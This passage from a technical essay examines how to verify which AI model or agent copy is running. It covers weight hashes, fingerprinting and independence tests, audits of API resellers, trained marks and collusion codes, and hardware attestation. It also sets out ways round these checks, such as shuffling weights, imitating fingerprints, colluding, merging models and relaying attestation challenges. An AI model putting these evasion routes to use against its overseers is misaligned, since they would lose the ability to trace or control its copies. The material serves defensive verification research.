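| Knowledge | Answering questions about memories and secrets | Yes |
| Physical biometric | Fingerprints or watermarks of the model | Yes |
| Behavioural biometric | Repeating distinctive earlier behaviour | Yes |
| Ownership | A unique item that the AI owns | Often, if A controls the item with a stored key |
| Location | A network address or a place in the hardware | No |
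| Guardian | Creators, users or other AIs who vouch for it | No |

Using several factors protects people because a thief has to get each one separately. If a thief has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting each of three factors, the chance of getting all three is one in a million. Copying an AI system supplies the first three factors in the table at once, so if the chance of copying A is 1 in 100, the chance of passing all three checks is also about 1 in 100.

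In Ziesche and Yampolskiy's version, the physical biometric identifies the model, which A and B share. For the behavioural factor, they suggest asking an image generator to draw a picture again from the same description, since another generator may draw it in a different style. This could distinguish two products, but not A from B, because B would draw in A's style. Because of random sampling, A might also fail to reproduce its own earlier picture closely, so a strict check could reject the genuine system.

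The ownership factor, as proposed, applies only to AIs that have legal personhood and could own things. Suppose A owned a unique digital item listed in a public register. Copying A would not create a second entry, and the item might still legally belong to A alone. But if A proves its ownership by signing with a stored key, its copy B can sign with the same key, and a bank that sees only the signature cannot tell whether A or B made it.

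Location does separate A from B if the bank observes it directly. If the bank asks each system where it is running, B may give A's address from memory. A location check is also hard to reconcile with another of Ziesche and Yampolskiy's claims, that an AI keeps its identity when its hardware changes. If the company moves its agent to a new server on Sunday, the agent will fail Monday's location check, although by their definition it is still the same AI.

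How much a guardian helps depends on how the guardian tells A and B apart. A guardian who decides by questioning them is in the same position as the bank and will pick the original half the time. An employee who started the copying at noon can say which server the copy was made from, and the company can say which system it has authorized to make payments.

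## Weight hashes and model fingerprints identify the model, not the copy

Even when the bank cannot tell A from B, it can try to find out which model is behind both requests. The company may do the same if it suspects that its supplier has switched to a cheaper model. Researchers now have good methods for this. Some require the whole weight file and others only a few hundred answers, and they do not all use the same definition of "the same model".

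### Hashing and signing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one. A developer and a customer can use this to check a model:

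1. The developer computes the hash of the finished weight file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key and publishes the signature alongside the model.
3. The customer downloads the file and computes its hash again.
4. The customer checks that the signature is valid for that hash under the developer's public key.

If the check succeeds, the customer has exactly the file the developer signed. It fails if someone has altered a single weight, but also if they have only rounded the weights to save memory or stored the same numbers in a different file format.

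An engineer who hashed the weight files on both servers in the payment example would get the same hash twice, and the developer's signature would be valid for both. The identity records in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* include a hash of the model's weights, and in one of the paper's examples two agents from the same release have the same hash. The paper therefore calls the hash a "partial identifier", which picks out a group of agents rather than a single one.

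The bank also never sees the weight file, so an agent could send the approved model's hash while running a different model. Otsuka and colleagues find a similar weakness in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended use. A model card doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

*Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* (Coslett, 2026) argues that systems that authenticate agents, credentials and files do not verify which neural network is running. The note is unreviewed, and Coslett has a commercial interest in the problem because his company has patent applications pending, but the distinction does not depend on his measurements. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* makes the same criticism of SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying running software, which can show which program is running on which machine but not which weights it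 uses.

An agent can keep its identity when it moves to a new model, and two companies can run different agents on the same model. A and B share both an agent identity and a model identity, so checking both still would not distinguish them.

### Testing whether two models are related

A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not whether two different files are related. Researchers use fingerprints for that. The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* defines a model fingerprint as a distinctive signature that others can verify and associate with the model. Some methods mark the model by deliberately changing it to add a signature. Others use distinctive features left by ordinary training.

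Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. *EverTracer* (2025) describes several ways to look for these traces. An auditor comparing two models can treat each model's weights as one long vector and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The auditor can also give both models the same text and compare their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

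To interpret a similarity score, we need to know how similar two unrelated models would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides that baseline. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights.

As Glukhov noted, the units in a hidden layer can change places without affecting the output, and the usual training methods are equally likely to produce any ordering. An auditor can therefore shuffle the first model's units at random 99 times and compare each shuffled version, along with the original, to the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original ordering should match the second model no better than the shuffled ones do. If one descends from the other, their units still correspond one to one, and the original ordering matches better than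 all 99. The probability of this happening if the models are unrelated (the p-value) is 1 in 100.

Zhu and colleagues devised a faster version of the test that can give much smaller p-values. It matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. They tried it on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, an open model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had negligible p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

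Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of two models trained separately. A fingerprint of ancestry can therefore survive changes that make a model behave quite differently.

A thief could defeat the first test by shuffling the stolen model's units, which would not change its answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to resist this. It pairs units between the two models twice, using a different set of weights from each layer each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. The thief would apparently have to shuffle both sets of weights in the same way, so the pairings would still agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread out as valid p-values should be. Its scores for related pairs were close to zero, and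 stayed very small even when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at each of four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. So a verifier with access to the weights can tell apart even models this similar.

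If A and B are exact copies, however, every unit in A has a perfect match in B, so the test shows the strongest possible relationship. The result would be the same if B were a backup, a stolen copy or a second download of the published model. Comparing each with the developer's original file doesn't distinguish them either, because both get the same score.

A developer can sometimes test whether another model descends from its own, even without seeing the other model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests of whether a model, or a piece of text, is independent of the developer's model. The tests require the developer's training data, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

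### One test in full

Most customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's answers but does not let them examine its weights. They therefore have to identify the model from its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that fingerprints taken from answers are less reliable, because answers vary from run to run while the weights stay fixed.

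*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that suits an agent like the company's because it examines which tools a model chooses. Models trained to use tools develop preferences among tools that do the same job. The auditor compares a suspect API's tool choices with those of a reference known to run the claimed model.

The null hypothesis is that both systems choose tools with the same probabilities in every situation. The auditor prepares 20 situations, each with several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and a request that favours none of them. The auditor presents each situation to each system 50 times, shuffling the tools each time, which gives 1,000 choices per system.

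For each option in each situation, the auditor calculates φ, the share of a system's 1,000 choices that went to that option. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between the reference (R) and the suspect (S):

T = Σ (φᴿ − φˢ)²

Suppose that in one situation the reference chooses the three email services 30, 15 and 5 times, and the suspect chooses them 20, 20 and 10 times. The differences in φ are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, so this situation adds 0.00015 to T.

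To find out how large T could be by chance, the auditor pools the 100 choices from each situation, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and recalculates T. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times and rejects the null hypothesis if the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, which limits false alarms to 5%.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to 36 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The lack of false alarms is limited evidence that they are rare, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce none in 36 trials about one time in six. The test also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine of OpenAI's closed models.

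If the auditor uses A as the reference and B as the suspect, the null hypothesis is true, but the test will still falsely reject it up to 5% of the time. Taking more samples would not change this, so the perfect score on 630 pairs does not show that the test can tell A and B apart.

### Audits of companies that sell access to models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out a way for customers to test whether an API serves the same model as a reference, and later work builds on it. The test collects texts from both and counts the positions at which pairs of texts agree. If texts from the same source agree with one another more than texts from different sources do, the two systems probably differ. With ten texts for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model.

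Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial API services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. A failure did not prove that the company had switched models, because compressing the weights or changing the settings can also alter the answers. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

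The problem is more serious among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions to a model and looks for the nearest match in a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the nearest match was not the model being sold. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

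In tests on systems whose true model was known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest systems and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. One failed check is therefore good evidence of substitution, but not proof. A pass does not prove that the service runs the model it claims, and the service may change models the next day.

One of their results shows that a matching fingerprint does not guarantee matching performance. At all three services, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The cause is unknown.

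*KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, where even its mistakes can be consistent enough to help identify it. Across 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a seller and rejected none of the 16 genuine services.

A dishonest seller can make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by running the claimed model locally and measuring how surprising each answer is to it:

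z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise under the model at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A high z means that the claimed model is unlikely to write that answer. Honest sellers also use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with what honest settings produce.

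With 200 requests, the method flagged no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest services. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and it failed completely in one of the other three. Under ordinary user settings, it detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. The older model was the same in both cases, so detection can depend as much on how a company serves a model as on which model it is.

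A seller who knows how the audit works can also prepare for it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which further training let a weaker model imitate another model's fingerprint. An imitator needs this training because its weights differ from the real model's, but an exact copy passes the audit without it.

### Changed instructions and changed memory

Companies often add their own instructions to a model, and these can change its answers without changing its weights. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, added instructions caused Gao's test to report a different model 67% of the time, and a second test to do so 53% of the time. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the second test checks whether one answer from the API ranks among about 100 from a local copy of the model as chance would predict. The tool-choice test gave a false alarm only 7% of the time, because instructions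 rarely changed which tool the model preferred.

A 67% result is very poor for a customer who wants to know which model is running, but the more sensitive test might help someone tell apart two agents on the same model. The table compares the methods on the kinds of difference two systems can have.

| What differs | Hash of the weight file | Ancestry test on the weights | Test on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
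| Weights, from separate training | Different | Unrelated | Usually different |
| Weights, after further training of one | Different | Related | Often different |
| Instructions only | Same | Related | Depends on the test and the instructions |
| Memory only | Same | Related | Different if the questions touch on what changed |
| Nothing (A and B at noon) | Same | Related | Same |

Memory tests depend even more on the choice of questions. If the company restores its agent from last week's backup, a question about yesterday's invoices will distinguish the restored agent from the current one, but a question about email services probably won't. An engineer with access to both servers can instead hash the instructions and memory files, which will reveal any change but won't show which version the company wants in charge. Those hashes also match for A and B at noon.

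### Models that recognise their own writing

A model might be able to do the checking itself by recognising its own answers. Davidson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They had models write "security questions", whose answers might reveal which model gave them, and then asked each model to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Many of the questions asked for an arbitrary choice, such as naming any person, object or concept. The idea is that a model aware of its own habits would know which choice it tends to make.

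Some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time on certain questions. But no more than five models exceeded 70% on any single question, and models did no better with questions they had written themselves than with questions from other models. The researchers thought a series of well-chosen questions might still let models recognize their own answers accurately. The experiment is from 2024, and newer models may do better.

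Better self-recognition would help a model tell its own answers from another model's. Suppose a model can accurately predict that it answers "lighthouse" to a certain question 20% of the time and that a rival does so 1% of the time. If the two models were equally likely to have been asked, a "lighthouse" answer is 20 times as likely to be its own as the rival's.

But if A has to decide whether it or B wrote "lighthouse", each had a 20% chance of writing it, so the answer doesn't help A decide. A model that knew its own habits perfectly would recognise B's answer as the kind of thing it would write. If the bank used A as a witness and asked whether B's payment request was in A's style, A would correctly say yes.

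### The ABCD framework

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* combines several of these checks in its ABCD framework. The framework aims to connect a running agent to a model (algorithmic fingerprint), a pattern of behaviour (behavioural fingerprint), a key (cryptographic identity) and a responsible person (delegation).

| Part of the framework | What it records | What B has at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fingerprint | Weight hash, architecture and version | The same |
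| Behavioural fingerprint | Measures such as response time and refusal rate | The same habits, though response time may depend on the server |
| Cryptographic identity | An identifier and a public key | The same, with the matching private key |
| Delegation | The owner's permission, with limits and dates | The same, because the permission names the shared identifier |

The behavioural check is meant to catch somebody who keeps an agent's credentials but replaces its model. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and its owner receives an alert if the response time changes by more than 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger the alert, but 230 would not. According to the paper, the check misses any replacement whose effects stay within the limits.

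Response time might distinguish A from B if their servers run at different speeds. If B's server is slower, requests to B could trigger the alert even though nobody has changed the model. But the company could cause the same alert by moving A to a slower server, and if B's server is as fast as A's, there will be no alert.

The paper also proves that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of impersonating the agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures. It adds that copying a model does not by itself provide the key, which helps against a thief who takes only the weights, but B has the key. Special hardware could have kept the key from being copied, but the framework does not require it because its designers want the framework to work on as many systems as possible.

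The delegation rules do not stop B either. The framework allows an action if the named person owns the agent and has granted permission for the action, and that permission has not expired or been revoked. At 12:05, B's request meets these conditions, just as A's does.

The cryptographic and delegation parts could still separate the two systems if the company treated them differently. If it revoked the permission, both A and B would lose access, because they use the same identifier. The company could then give one of them a new key and a permission tied to it, but it would first have to decide which system should continue and make sure that only that one received the key.

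## Marking each copy before it is handed out

A developer can avoid the problem of identical copies by making a small, unique change to each copy of a model before handing it out, and recording who receives which copy. If a copy later turns up where it should not be, the developer reads this mark and looks up the recipient. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, propose this for software, documents, music and video, and expect the threat of detection to deter recipients from leaking. They and most later writers call these deliberate marks fingerprints too.

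Suppose the developer of the payment agent's model licenses it to 1,000 companies, which run it on their own servers. Ten yes-or-no marks would give each company a different pattern, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This works if the companies act alone, so most of the theory is about collusion, in which several companies compare their copies, find where the marks differ, and produce a new copy that matches none of theirs. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, warn that the new copy may even match an innocent recipient's copy.

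### Tracing recipients who collude

In *Tracing Traitors* (1994), Chor, Fiat and Naor looked for ways to trace leaks from broadcasters and databases. In pay television, each subscriber has a decoder containing secret keys, and dishonest subscribers can use their keys to build an illegal decoder. In the simplest scheme, as Blayer and Tassa restate it, the broadcaster chooses c, the largest number of colluders it wants to resist. Each decoder has a series of positions, and each position holds one of 4c possible keys. For 1,000 subscribers, 5 colluders and a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, the scheme's formula gives 133 positions, with 20 possible keys for each.

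The broadcaster accuses the subscriber whose keys match the illegal decoder in the most positions. With five colluders, at least one must have supplied 27 or more of the 133 keys. An innocent subscriber matches in only about 7 positions by chance.

It is harder to make 20 versions of every scene in a film. Boneh and Shaw concentrated on codes that need only two. The distributor cuts the film into short segments, makes two almost identical versions of each, and gives every customer a different sequence of versions, which amounts to a string of 0s and 1s. Boneh and Shaw rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can detect and change a mark only where their copies differ. If all of them have a 1 at some position, the copy they produce also has a 1 there.

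Even under this assumption, the issuer can never be certain of an accusation based on a code with two versions per position. For any three recipients, suppose a leaked copy has, at every position, the version that at least two of them have. Any two of the three could have made it by using their shared version where their copies agree and choosing the majority version where they differ. Each of the three can therefore say that the other two made it alone. The issuer has to accept some chance of error and try to keep it small.

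Boneh and Shaw's codes achieve this, but their length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), Tardos reduced the growth to the square of that number and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

### An example with 1,000 recipients

Tardos's method works as follows:

1. For each position, the issuer secretly draws a probability p, which is usually close to 0 or 1.
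2. The issuer puts a 1 at that position in each recipient's copy with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy leaks, the issuer looks at every position where it has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).
4. The issuer accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If p is 0.01, a recipient gains 9.95 points for sharing the 1 and loses 0.10 for not sharing it. The gain is large because sharing a rare mark is strong evidence. If p is 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 1. An innocent recipient's gains and losses average zero. Colluders would like to avoid rare marks, but where p is close to 0 or 1, they will often all have the same version and cannot change it.

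The length of the code, m, and the threshold, z, are:

m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

z = 20c⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance of accusing one particular innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 recipients, an issuer that wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing any innocent recipient must set ε to 1 in 1,000,000. The logarithm is then 13.8, which rounds up to 14. For 5 colluders, m is 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 positions and z is 20 × 5 × 14 = 1,400 points.

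An innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of at most √35,000, or about 187, so the threshold is more than seven standard deviations above the average. To show that the code catches a colluder, Tardos considers the five colluders' combined score. If it reaches 7,000, at least one of them must have reached 1,400.

Later papers disagree about how likely the code is to miss all five. Blayer and Tassa give Tardos's bound as ε^(c/4), which is about 1 in 30 million here. Laarhoven and de Weger give a weaker bound in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), ε^(√c/4), or about 1 in 2,300. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues say in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that Tardos's proof only covers codes designed for at least seven colluders.

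The example does not depend on who is right, because Laarhoven and de Weger prove that a shorter code works against any group of two or more colluders. Their code also uses the positions where the leaked copy has a 0, which Tardos ignored. Its length is 23.79c² ln(1/ε), and in the example the chance that it fails to identify any colluder is at most one in a million.

| Recipients | Colluders | Positions in Tardos's code | Positions in Laarhoven and de Weger's code |
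|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 35,000 | 8,217 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 52,500 | 12,326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 140,000 | 32,868 |

Tardos's code must be four times as long to handle twice as many colluders, but only 50% longer to handle a thousand times as many recipients. If more recipients collude than the issuer planned for, the risk of accusing an innocent recipient doesn't increase, but the code may fail to identify any of the colluders.

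In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 could usually replace Tardos's 100, which would mean fewer than 2,800 positions. They also suggest that an issuer can accept missing the colluders half the time, since pirates tend to pirate again and get caught later. That is reasonable for films, but a thief who has published a model's weights once has no need to do it again, so a model developer should want a lower miss rate.

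### How a neural network carries the marks

Films have little room for marks. According to Škorić and colleagues, a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute of video, so 35,000 positions would take 83 hours of film. A neural network has millions or billions of weights. A developer can put marks in those weights or in the network's answers.

*DeepMarks* (2018) describes an early method that puts each user's code into the statistical distribution of the weights in different layers. The marked networks were about as accurate as unmarked ones, and the marks withstood collusion among users, further training and pruning (the removal of some weights). But the tests used only two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and two network designs, so they provide little evidence about large language models. A developer also needs access to the suspect model's weights to read these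 marks.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark a model through its answers. Each mark pairs a secret question with a response that the developer trains the model to give. Anyone who knows the questions can then check a suspect model through an API.

Choosing the pairs is the difficult part. A host can filter out questions made of random characters, so the questions should look ordinary. But training a model to answer ordinary questions with random words damages it, so Nasery and colleagues choose sensible but uncommon responses. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. The original model would have given the chosen response only 1.4% of the time on average. During training, they keep the weights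 close to their original values and mix in ordinary text from the model.

With this method they put 24,576 marks into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Marks that paired ordinary questions with random responses had caused a significant drop once there were more than 256. They then trained the marked models further on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, to see how many marks would survive.

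| Responses in the 1,024 marks | Measures to protect quality | Benchmark score | Marks surviving further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The developer has to trade the model's quality against the marks' durability, because the measures that protect the benchmark score also make the marks easier to lose. The share of marks that survives falls as the developer adds more, but it was still over 60% with 8,192 marks.

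Losing a quarter of the marks hardly matters for proving where a model came from. As long as the random choices stay secret, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 3 chance of giving the right response to any one question. By Nasery and colleagues' formula, the chance that it answers more than half of 1,024 questions correctly is below 1 in 10²⁴. The developer still needs many questions, because each check may reveal the ones it uses, and other hosts could then block them.

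### Where marks fail

Companies with differently marked copies of a model can collude to find marks by comparing the copies' answers and noticing where they differ. Nasery and colleagues give each mark to a random selection of copies, so that any group of colluders will probably share some marks that they cannot find this way. In one experiment, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each mark. With 2,048 marks, a copy carries about 498 and shares about 121 of them with any other copy, so a company acting alone is easy to identify. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, the method almost always identified at least one colluder once there were more than 2,048 marks.

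Nasery and colleagues prove that a number of marks proportional to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹ is enough against K colluders. That number is about 770 times as large for five colluders as for three, while the same change makes the code 2.8 times as long under Tardos's formula. The number of marks actually needed may be much lower than the number they can prove sufficient. Nasery and colleagues expect large groups to be rare, because colluders who run K models for every question pay K times as much. This argument does not apply to merging, which combines the weights of several models into one that costs no more to run than any of them.

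A developer might try to combine the two approaches by using trained responses to carry Laarhoven and de Weger's code. For 1,000 recipients and 5 colluders, each copy would need about 4,100 responses on average, well within the capacity that Nasery and colleagues found. But further training erases some marks even where all the colluders' copies agree, which the marking assumption rules out, so the proof no longer applies. The developer would need a code that tolerates lost marks as well as colluders. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of collusion and further training to later research.

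There is less evidence on merging. *EverTracer* describes a mark that identifies a model's owner rather than each recipient. The developer trains the model on chosen texts and later checks whether it assigns them unusually high probabilities. This check only works if the service running the model reveals those probabilities. The paper reports that the mark is robust and tests it against pruning and merging, but calls the range of those tests limited. It also says nobody has systematically studied attacks designed to make a model forget such texts.

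### Marks on A and B

Suppose the developer had supplied the company with two separately marked copies of the model, one for each server. Their weights would differ, so the developer could tell them apart by asking the secret questions, even if their instructions, memories and credentials were the same. The bank would need the developer's help to tell them apart, and it would need the company to say which one may make payments.

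But B is a copy of A's whole state, including its marks, so the developer's test returns the same recipient for both. Laarhoven and de Weger define a "user" as one marked copy, so a person who holds several differently marked copies counts as several users. Under this definition, A and B are a single user, even if a thief is running one of them.

Marks don't help if the company uses the model through the developer's API, because the company never receives a copy of the weights and the developer may run thousands of instances from one file.

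An investigator who finds B on an unfamiliar server can still tell from its marks that it descends from the copy the developer issued to the company, and not from any of the other 999. The marks don't identify the running instance or the person who started it, so the investigator can't tell from them whether the company made B as a backup, an employee leaked it or a thief stole it. The company may also dispute the evidence that B came from its copy, because the developer knows every company's marks and could have leaked a matching copy itself.

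## Tying a copy to one piece of hardware

Whoever copied A at noon took everything stored on the first server, including the developer's marks, but not the server itself. The company can keep A's private key from being copied by storing it in a security chip in the server that signs messages but never releases the key, as Ganesan's design for coding agents does. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without some tie to hardware.

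A signature from the chip shows which machine handled a message, but that machine could be running any software. The chip therefore also signs a description of the software the machine has loaded. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation.

### An attestation step by step

Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip separate from the main processor. If the first server has one, an attestation to the bank works like this:

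1. At the factory, the chip's maker gives it a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip later creates a second key for signing attestations, and the certificate helps to prove that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The company enrols the public half of the attestation key with the bank.
3. Whenever the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The last item can be the weight file.
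4. The bank sends a new random number, r, as in any challenge and response.
5. The chip signs r together with m, its running record of the hashes.
6. The bank checks that the certificate comes from a maker it trusts, that nobody has revoked it, that the signature is valid, that r is the number it sent, and that m is the value it expects for the approved software.

The chip keeps m in a register that starts at zero. No program can set the register directly. It can only add a hash:

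new m = SHA-256(old m followed by the new hash)

If a thief alters the payment software or a single weight, the final m will be different, and no later program can feasibly change it back. The first program, usually part of the server's firmware, is the weak point because no earlier program measures it.

Standard set-ups measure the start-up software but not the model's weights, so the company has to add that measurement itself. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, this means hashing 140 gigabytes every time the server starts.

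### What the bank learns about A and B

Suppose the second server has a genuine chip of its own. B runs the same software and weights as A, so its chip produces the same m. The bank can tell B from A only because B's reply comes from a key the company never enrolled. The bank will refuse B if it accepts only the enrolled key, but it will accept both systems if it accepts any genuine machine running approved software.

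Even the stricter bank learns only which machine signed, not whether its software is the earlier copy. If somebody stops both systems at 12:03, swaps their files and restarts them, B will be running on the first server. That server's chip will sign the usual m, and the bank will accept B and refuse A.

The measurement also reveals little about A's memory. If the company included the memory in m, the expected value would change with every invoice, and the bank would have to know each new value in advance. If the company leaves it out, the bank can't tell whether A is working from today's memory or last week's backup, unless it also has something like a counter that can only go up. Otsuka and colleagues find the same limit in attested credentials for running software, which show that the other party is a trusted process but not what it will do next.

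### Protected memory and GPUs

A TPM does not protect the rest of the machine. An attacker who takes over the operating system while A is running can copy A out of memory and use the chip to sign. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) address this by encrypting the memory of one program or of one virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share a physical server with others. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the host's operating system never holds the memory keys and the hardware signs a measurement of the software at launch.

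If a TEE works as intended, a thief who controls the first server's operating system can't make B from A's running state. Someone with the original files could still start another copy elsewhere. To prevent that, the company can encrypt the stored weights and credentials and have a key service release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation it accepts. The company can then make another working copy only by configuring the service to accept another machine.

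Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100, then the only widely available GPU with this protection, encrypted data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between H100s. The 2026 benchmark paper describes the newer Blackwell GPUs as encrypting the weights, prompts and generated text in GPU memory, on the connection to the main processor and on the links between GPUs.

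A GPU has its own attestation process, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes in detail. NVIDIA fuses a secret into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so a GPU with altered firmware should have a different key. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two of them, and the driver software supplies the other three. The verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, then fetches the GPU's signed report. NVIDIA also provides the reference measurements and offers to run the whole check remotely. A bank that uses these services has to trust NVIDIA at almost every step.

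The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, but not the model's weights. To verify the weights, the bank needs the main processor's report on the virtual machine, and the measurement in that report must include them. On Blackwell, the verifier checks both reports, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates and measurements pass.

### Moves, repairs and clones

The bank can accept only one enrolled machine or any approved machine, and the drawbacks of each option depend on the situation. The table applies when the hardware works properly and the bank takes no other precautions.

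| Event | Bank accepts only the enrolled machine | Bank accepts any genuine machine with approved software |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies A to a second server | Refuses B | Accepts both |
| The company moves A to a new server | Refuses A until the company enrols the new chip | Accepts A |
| A's security chip fails | Refuses A until the company enrols a replacement | Accepts A on another machine |
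| B runs on the same server as A | May accept both | Accepts both |
| Someone clones A's virtual machine, including a simulated security chip | Accepts both | Accepts both |
| B forwards the bank's challenges to A's server | Accepts B | Accepts B |

When the company moves A to a new machine, the hardware key has to stay in the old one. The company must ask the bank to accept the new machine's key and stop accepting the old key, and anyone who can give that instruction can also enrol B. A thief may find it easier to deceive the employee who handles enrolment than to break into a chip.

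*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental internet draft, keeps an agent's identity separate from its hardware. The identity is permanent, but its owner can add a device or disable one that is lost or compromised. Drake argues that tying identities to chips makes mass fraud too expensive, since a thousand false identities would need a thousand devices. However, any number of copies can still share one identity, because a single chip can sign for all of them.

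A repair can make a machine fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory. NVIDIA warns that this changes the GPU's measurements, so older drivers report a mismatch. A bank that sees A fail its attestation therefore can't conclude that it is talking to B.

Two copies can also run on one machine. NVIDIA supports several protected virtual machines on a single server, each with its own GPU. If A and B ran in two of them, the same main processor would sign both their reports, but their GPUs would have different identities, and the bank could enrol A's GPU. The company could also have each virtual machine create a private key in protected memory when it starts, and have the processor include the public half in its signed report. The keys would then differ even if the virtual machines started from the same files.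 But each key would be part of the running state, so it would be only as safe as the memory encryption.

Virtual machines often have a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. Drake lists virtual TPMs among components whose keys "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred". Whether that is true of a virtual TPM depends on the host, which stores the TPM's contents as data. If an administrator copies that data along with the virtual machine, both copies have the same key and pass the same checks. A careful host gives every clone a new virtual TPM, but the bank has to trust that the host did so.

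### Relayed challenges and reply times

If the person running B has access to the first server, B can pass a hardware check by forwarding the bank's random number to A's chip and sending back the signed reply. The signature is genuine and the random number is new, so all the bank's checks succeed. In an old puzzle, a beginner uses the same method to hold her own against two chess grandmasters at once. She plays white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board.

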